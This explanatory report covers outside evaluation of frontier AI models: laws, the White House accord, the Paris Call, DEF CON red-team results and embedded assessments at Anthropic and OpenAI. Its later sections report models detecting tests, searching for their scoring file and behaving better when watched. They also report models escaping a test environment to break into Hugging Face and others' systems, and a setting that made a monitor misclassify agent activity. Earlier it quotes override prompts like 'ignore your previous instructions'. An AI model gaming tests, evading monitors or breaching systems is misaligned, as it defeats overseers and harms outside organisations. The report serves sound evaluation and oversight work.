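| Paris Call (2026) | Support for independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Voluntary |

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate such models, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

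The code of practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search early and cannot find anyone suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies by other means. The code comes closer than the other measures to making outside evaluation a normal part of compliance, but the developer still chooses the evaluator.

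California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, to report to what extent outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. A company can comply by truthfully reporting that it used none. An earlier bill would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In 2025, New York passed a law similar to California's, to take effect in 2027.

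There is no comparable federal law. Congress is at an impasse and President Trump still opposes legislation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Executive order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. This alarmed officials and helped persuade the White House to support some safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump signed executive order 14409 on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text, which sets out this process:

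1. Government agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer work together to select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

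The 30 days are a maximum, so the order does not guarantee the government a full week of access. An earlier draft proposed access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. The process covers only cyber abilities, and the order expressly does not require a licence or approval for new models.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary process could miss risks if major developers stay out, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also notes that the administration had taken a different approach by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

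The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the current arrangement, in which the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside government can check these decisions, even when a model falls just below the threshold. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money and already handle classified work. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

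### Auditors by the end of December

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The controls are meant to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and prevent it from hacking other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

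The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An auditor might check that a company followed its own procedures without trying to break the model. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord fails to define who may carry out these assessments or what independence requires. A firm that helped design the controls, for example, might later have to judge its own work. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter accreditation rules, but the objection is sound, because two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different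 quality.

### The Paris Call

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Developers promise less in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November. They promise to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators" where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could keep the promise without changing anything.

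Other parts of the declaration are firmer. The signers agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include red-teaming methods and stress-test results. This would address the lack of a common reporting standard, although the signers would still decide what was too sensitive to publish. They also commit to comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise, under oversight that includes independent evaluation. The strength of this commitment depends on what each country requires.

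The published lists of signers of the declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on Canada's list. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

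*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the discussions. The declaration set no common limits on acceptable risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak. Google and Meta had already promised in Washington to hire auditors, but unlike the Paris signers, they did not promise to publish their evaluations in a form that outsiders could compare.

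## Public exercises and the debate over who defines harm, 2023 to 2026

Once government institutes and evaluation groups began testing AI systems, developers no longer picked every outside tester, but the new testers were still specialists. Since 2023, critics have argued that ordinary users, and people affected by others' use of AI, should help decide what counts as harm. GPT-4's outside testers, for example, had been mostly Western professionals and academics. One response to this criticism was to open testing to anyone who wanted to take part.

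### 2,244 people in Las Vegas

In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and AI Village ran the exercise with support from the White House. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

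Participants picked from 21 tasks, talked to a model, and submitted the conversation for grading if they thought they had succeeded. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, link each task to a principle in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement on how automated systems should treat people. For example, getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number came under privacy, and getting it to state a stereotype came under discrimination.

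The organisers chose in advance which harms the public would test for. One task did ask for any harmful response, as long as participants avoided the techniques described on a handout, but it accounted for only 678 of the 17,469 conversations.

Graders accepted 2,702 submissions, an overall success rate of 15.5% if measured against all conversations, or about 42% if measured against the 6,384 that participants submitted. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024) gives success rates for some tasks as shares of submissions. The table combines these rates with the number of conversations from the slides.

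| Task: get the model to... | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Do arithmetic wrongly | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Grant administrator rights on a company network | 1,378 | More than half |
| Misstate US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
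| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

It was easy to get models to make factual errors and much harder to get them to make openly cruel statements, probably because safety training had concentrated on preventing cruelty. These figures describe models from the summer of 2023, and models have improved greatly since, particularly at arithmetic.

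The figures also don't measure how common each harm is. Participants were competing for graphics cards worth $4,500 each, so they had reason to choose tasks they could finish quickly. The credit card, arithmetic and network tasks made up 31% of all conversations. For several of the misinformation tasks, the model's errors had to be provable from Wikipedia alone. This made grading practical but ruled out mistakes that only a specialist would recognise.

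Some familiar tricks rarely or never worked. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed all 580 times, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). Prompts beginning "You are a", which usually give the model a role to play, worked in 9.8% of 2,413 attempts. Questions with a false premise were more promising. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one participant asked how its position as the world's biggest producer affected the world economy, the model described the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore".

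An ordinary user could make the same mistake without trying to trick anybody. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a co-author of the event's report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that reinforce users' misconceptions. Testers who think only about attackers could easily miss this problem.

The organisers published their report in April 2024, almost eight months after the event. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's summary and an account of its limits. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards. The data did not identify which company's model gave each answer, so readers could not tell whose model had failed or check whether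 that company had fixed the problem. The report's authors included people from Google and Cohere, which had both supplied models, though the authors said they had worked independently.

### From bad answers to flaw reports

The 2024 exercise at DEF CON gave outsiders a clearer way to bring about changes. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They looked for errors and omissions in the documentation's account of the model's abilities and hazards. A panel from OLMo's safety programme decided which reports justified changing the documentation and paid for those.

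CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls this event "less flashy and more procedural" than the first, because participants now needed evidence of a wider flaw, not just a single prompt that produced a bad answer. Such evidence is more useful to a developer but takes more skill to collect. The developer's own people still judged the reports.

Other organisers worked with governments. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, respond to two criticisms of existing practice. One is that in-house teams favour harm categories created by developers over those that users might put forward. The other is that standard lists of harms are too general to use in a particular country or product. Kennedy and colleagues describe three exercises that Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in late 2024:

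- In an online exercise linked to a NIST pilot, 457 adults living in the United States tested three models. They tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide.
- Organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers to form two teams for a security conference in October. The teams tested office software from four suppliers for six kinds of risk taken from a NIST list, and also assessed how useful the list was for red teaming.
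- With Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), participants from nine countries tested models for bias in English and regional languages.

The conference exercise came closest to letting outsiders question the categories, but they were commenting on a government agency's list. The organisers had also picked them for their scores, and people who are good at attacking a model may not be the people it is most likely to harm.

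Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises can produce "meaningful results" and would work in many countries. But their paper gives no success rates and does not report what the testers thought of NIST's list. Several of its authors worked for the organisations that ran the exercises. The designs are promising, but the paper offers little evidence that the public found harms outside developers' categories.

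Singapore held a second challenge in 2026, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The subject changed from bias to data leaks from AI applications. IMDA describes the participants as experts in fields such as AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics, so the group was more like an international expert panel than the crowd at DEF CON.

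### When red teaming becomes "security theater"

Bringing in more testers doesn't settle what they are supposed to achieve. For their 2024 survey, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises, which covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON. The people running the exercises disagreed about nearly every part of the design.

Some public exercises had a specific goal, such as finding risks to national security, but more asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general. Organisers hoped that broad instructions would lead to varied findings, but testers with little time often kept returning to whichever risk was easiest to trigger.

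The testers were handpicked experts, crowds or language models. Organisers gave experts more time and sometimes a model without its safeguards. Crowd members used the model through an API and spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. If the experts found more serious faults, their better access may have been part of the reason.

The research papers also differed in what they assumed an attacker could do. In some, the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data or had enough computing power to search automatically for strings of text that defeat the safeguards. A model that was safe against the first kind of attacker could still be vulnerable to the others.

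Feffer and colleagues divided the papers by type of risk. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what it is or how bad it is, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if everyone agrees that the output is unacceptable. Their examples of consentive risks are leaked private data and phishing material. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither.

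They conclude that researchers have put too much effort into outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts. This focus can itself cause harm, since a model trained to avoid anything doubtful may refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke. But people can disagree about the "consentive" examples too, because a company that trains its staff to spot phishing may have a good reason to ask for a sample email. Deciding which risks are beyond dispute therefore also involves deciding what counts as harm.

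All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold its model. The developers often gave few details of their fixes, and none of the exercises came with a full account of its costs. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team may recommend it but cannot enforce it. Apollo Research later advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, but the decision was still Anthropic's.

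One criticism of red teaming is that it can become "security theater", meaning something that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. On this view, officials and companies present red teaming as an answer to a very wide range of risks, but any one exercise covers only a few of them, and nobody has agreed on what it must include or what its organisers must report or fix. A company can therefore announce that it has red-teamed a model while the public learns almost nothing about how safe the model is.

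This objection is about how people use the results, and the tests can still be useful. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The evidence comes from public documents, so some companies may have done more follow-up work than they disclosed. But the objection still stands because the public has only those documents to go on.

### Asking whether to build the system at all

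*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute Data & Society, examined the public's role through interviews with 26 people and observation of three public events. It found that such events let people evaluate only systems that companies had already built. Participants could point out that a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but they had no chance to say that nobody should build a legal chatbot. The researchers ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

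They do see value in the events as public education, because participants learn how models fail. For accountability, they want people's everyday experience of harm to influence a system early in its development. They also want red teams to examine the organisation behind the model. Research has traced disasters such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger partly to routine practices inside organisations, and typing prompts into a finished product won't reveal those practices.

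*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes a procedure based on this criticism. It combines "micro-level" testing of the model with "macro-level" testing of the whole project, in seven stages from inception to retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and who might lose if the system works as planned. At the design stage, it would ask how people could come to rely too much on the system and whether anyone could monitor it properly.

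The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, contributed to both works, so they are not independent. Their proposal would bring AI red teaming closer to the older military practice of challenging a plan before anyone carries it out. It would also require companies to show outsiders their plans and internal procedures, which they have been much slower to share than models. Neither work reports a trial showing that macro-level red teaming prevents more harm.

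### Protection for uninvited testers

People who look for faults without an invitation may lose their accounts, as some DALL·E 2 users did. Researchers later got ChatGPT to reveal training data by making it repeat a word endlessly. According to Feffer and colleagues, the researchers told OpenAI about the attack and published their paper 90 days later, and OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after publication. OpenAI also changed its terms of use to forbid the attack.

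*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits over good-faith work, provided they followed accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts for the same work. To keep the second promise, developers need a way to tell researchers from criminals posing as researchers. The paper suggests that independent reviewers, such as universities, could vouch for applicants, so that developers would not choose their own critics.

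*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and several of the same colleagues, dealt with how testers report flaws. It proposed a standard form for reports and a disclosure programme at each developer that would accept more than conventional security holes. It also proposed a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a tester who reports it to only one company may leave the rest exposed.

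Software security already has similar arrangements, which took decades to develop. *To Err is AI* warns that without them, AI companies and the people who report flaws could start out as enemies. It also says that security practice doesn't fit language models perfectly, because they are probabilistic and may give a bad answer to only one request in a hundred.

Governments have not required AI companies to give outside researchers access to their models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU, the UK and the US had addressed outside access only to a limited extent, and that the British and American proposals were not binding. The Paris Call's standard format for evaluation findings would partly meet the demand for shared reporting, but it does not protect outsiders who test a model without permission.

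Developers have done more to support organised contests. Gray Swan, a security company, runs competitions in which anyone can attack AI agents, including some built on unreleased models, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Contestants have permission to attack, which removes much of the legal risk, but the permission covers only the targets and period that the organisers choose.

### Why Microsoft kept a team of its own

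The best-documented case for in-house testing is Microsoft's review of more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each threat by the system under test, the person using it, the techniques that person uses, the weakness that lets those techniques work, and the effect. The person need not be an attacker, so the scheme also covers someone in distress who gets a harmful reply from a chatbot.

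One of their cases was an AI video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video that caused the server to send requests to other machines inside the company's network, and could then gain access that ordinary users did not have. The fix was to update FFmpeg and isolate it from the network.

Nobody could have found this fault by asking the language model difficult questions, because the model was working normally. The case supports Microsoft's argument that red teams should test complete products and that AI systems still have old security problems. Outside testers who receive only a chat window or an API may never see such a component.

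According to the review, testers should begin with what a system can do and where people will use it, since the same weakness matters more in a medical tool than in a story generator. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and real attackers tend to prefer them. The work is never finished, so the realistic aim is to make attacks take more effort than they are worth.

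Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that a language model can help judge whether an answer contains hate speech but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or CBRN weapons, where the team needs specialists. They add that testing in several languages requires people who know the cultures as well as the languages. For chatbots that talk to people in distress, the team consulted experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

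Working inside a company has other drawbacks. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 15 red teamers from various organisations and found organisational obstacles to their work, including the marginalisation of vulnerable red teamers. A company may employ someone who would notice a particular harm and still not listen to them. Microsoft's review is a poor source of evidence on this problem because the people who did the work wrote it.

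### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Eighteen months after the review, Microsoft made a much stronger case for outsiders. On 27 July 2026, it posted *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, in which Siva Kumar, a red team member and co-author of the review, announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). He wrote that many of the most serious failures require expertise, languages or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate", and that outside expertise was "no longer supplemental" and in many cases essential.

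Through EXTRA, Microsoft has funded AI safety and security research at 18 university laboratories on six continents. It is also using the program to build a network of specialists who will join its red teaming in areas that its own staff cannot fully cover. The network resembles the Red Teaming Network that OpenAI opened three years earlier.

The university gifts are more unusual, because the laboratories don't have to produce particular results for Microsoft and can choose their own questions. They are also small. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI*), and NYU (2026) reported the same amount. If all 18 received that much, the total was $450,000.

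Microsoft still selected the laboratories, and its announcement contains no terms for access to unreleased models or for publishing faults in Microsoft's products. A laboratory could use the money to study harms Microsoft had never considered, but it would have about as much influence as other outsiders over whether the company acted on them.

### What experts, the public and staff find

Experts have the clearest advantage where a layperson could not judge the answer, as in the biological tests of GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. The DEF CON results include nothing comparable, but the organisers set no tasks that required such knowledge.

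The public seems best at revealing what goes wrong in ordinary use. The false-premise questions at DEF CON and early users' reports of biased pictures from DALL·E 2 are good evidence of this. There is weaker evidence that large crowds also find harms specific to a language or culture. Only 414 conversations at DEF CON, or 2.4%, were for the task about harmful behaviour in other languages. In the GPT-4 tests, an invited expert, Roya Pakzad, compared English with Farsi.

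Staff do best when the fault lies in something outsiders cannot see, such as the training data of Gopher or DALL·E 2. Outsiders might have noticed that Gopher leaked phone numbers or that DALL·E 2 produced too few images of women, but they could not have traced the causes.

These examples aren't a fair comparison, because the three groups tested different models for different lengths of time, with different instructions and different judges. To compare the groups properly, researchers would have to give experts, members of the public and staff the same model and the same number of hours, then have judges grade the findings without knowing who made them.

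The public would probably gain the most from equal conditions. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources. They thought such a crowd might explore a wider range of risks, since its members would not rush towards the easiest ones, but would still need experts to evaluate its findings.

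## Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, 2026

Outside testers have rarely seen a developer's training data or its records of how staff use unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outsiders examine some of this material, usually on company premises. Evaluators had argued that tests of finished models missed some of the most serious risks.

### What tests of a finished model can miss

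Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, explains what this approach misses.

Developers use new models inside the company, often long before the public can. During that time, a model with aims its developers did not intend could set itself running without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before release would come too late to prevent either.

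The danger also depends on the company's procedures. A model that tries to get around its restrictions is likely to do less harm if monitoring software covers all its work and somebody responds to the warnings. Evaluators who can only send prompts to the model cannot check whether either is true.

A third problem is *evaluation awareness*, which Apollo Research (2026) defines as a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well until the test was over. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reported awareness rates of 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the file containing their scoring program. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased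 when they added it, so some good test results may reflect a model's belief that it is being tested.

Apollo had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but events that summer supported the argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At least one of the models was still unreleased, so a final check before release could not have prevented the incident. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing.

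A commentary in Fortune (2026) said the public knew about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. But the victim of a break-in may not be able to tell that an AI model was responsible, or what the developer's staff knew.

METR, a non-profit that studies how well models carry out long tasks, had already tried assessing companies as well as models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose.

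### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, defines an *embedded assessment* as one in which independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar safety work. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, where the developer can supply the computers, lock the room and control what leaves the building. This makes it safer to share sensitive material there than to send it over the internet. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

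METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. This red teaming targeted the company's own safeguards instead of a chatbot's answers.

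In July and August METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask how OpenAI had compiled its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

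Both engagements were short and narrow, but in September the companies promised more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders of AI companies saw such evaluators as the first step towards "pacing", or deliberately slowing, the development of the most advanced models. Outsiders with access to a company's systems could help convince its rivals that it had slowed down as promised.

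### Seven questions to settle first

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should answer before they start:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Any part of the developer's work, though the paper concentrates on internal use of AI | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models |
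| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with the developer giving reasons for any refusal |
| How long does the work last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
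| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Where do serious concerns go? | To nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | To an accountable senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if the problem remains |

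Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous work because companies keep changing their models and internal systems. A monitor that worked in March may miss activity in June if staff have since connected the agents to a new tool.

The proposed publication rules are meant to protect secrets without giving the developer control of the conclusions. The developer would see each report first and could remove a narrow range of sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and explain whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would then have to publish its response, including which recommendations it planned to adopt. Outsiders could therefore follow a finding through to a repair, which they often couldn't do after earlier red-teaming exercises.

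Developers have reasons to be wary of outside evaluators, who may overhear trade secrets and whose notes may end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. The work also takes up staff time. Few organisations are qualified to do it, so evaluators may have to neglect other testing.

Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies from other industries, including escorts, company laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than an employee who can move there directly.

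They also suggest exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. A company with such a clause could suppress a damaging report without disputing any of its findings, which could defeat the purpose of the assessment.

### What OpenAI asked assessors to check

On 22 September OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who had also led the company's 2024 account of its external red teaming. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the document depends on two definitions. A *safety claim* is a specific statement about a model's safety that evidence can test, together with its assumptions and limits. A *safety case* combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must also state what risk remains.

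One of the four priority areas OpenAI listed is the safety cases, which may concern training, evaluation, internal use or public release. Assessors would check whether the evidence supported each case and whether staff had kept to its conditions. They would also ask whether training had rewarded deception, cheating or getting around restrictions.

Assessors would also test OpenAI's safeguards, which is closer to earlier red teaming. With partial knowledge of how the system works, they would try to jailbreak it and check whether the safeguards prevented uplift in cyberattacks and biology. OpenAI also wanted authorised tests of agents under realistic conditions.

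The document's seven principles let developers request redactions and give them time to fix problems before assessors publish. A delay is normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that staff ignored a safety rule, because outsiders could not exploit that in the same way.

Starting from safety claims makes an assessment more precise, but it also lets the developer set the initial scope, which may leave out risks the company has overlooked. OpenAI wrote that assessors' access should help them "identify risks we may have missed". To do that, they need enough freedom to look beyond the claims.

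### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models) and Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of several of the projects, and Apollo and Transluce have published their own terms.

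| Assessor | Question or task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their developer's controls, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by analysing a model's internal workings | Its own researchers and software inside OpenAI |
| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples of saved versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
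| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests and records |

OpenAI chose these subjects, but the assessors have some freedom within them. METR, for example, can set its own priorities for the training run that OpenAI selected. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring.

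Apollo's project shows how an assessment based on safety claims is supposed to work. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make if it is to continue safely:

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developer's controls.
2. Strong tests and red teaming found no tendency to do so.
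3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Staff would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a lack of alarms is only reassuring if the monitor would have caught an attempt. Suppose a monitor catches one attempt in five. If a model makes ten independent attempts, the monitor has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of missing them all. An evaluator therefore has to test the monitor as well as read its records.

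### What the evaluators can publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing, equipment and a place to work. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

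Transluce controls the conclusions of its report. OpenAI can request the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the removals seriously affected its conclusions. An unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access.

A stricter rule applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one of these but cannot publish any results about it, though the board committee may learn of a problem. This is a serious limitation, because risks from unreleased models were one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies.

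Apollo Research plans two public reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request them just because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

Conversations with staff have separate rules. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI also keeps a list of approved employees. If someone not on the list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. These rules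 could prevent accidental leaks, but they could also discourage an employee from reporting that managers ignored a warning.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said talking to staff matters because "they help you find your blind spots."

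OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list. But Transluce, one of OpenAI's partners, says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, so it agrees with the critics that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism, but welcomes the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to go ahead voluntarily.

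### Independence without payment

Transluce refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure on an evaluator. OpenAI can still apply pressure in other ways, because it approves the staff, decides on access requests and can choose whom to invite again. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but have not settled the details. An evaluator in this position could worry that it would lose the next project if it wrote a harsh report, much as Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021.

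Goodfire's role is harder to describe as independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to criticise a company that has considered buying it.

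Evaluators with these relationships can still do useful work. A contractor who finds a fault in a training run may do more for safety than an independent critic who never sees the run.

### "One part of one model's training"

Less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Apollo complained publicly about its access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

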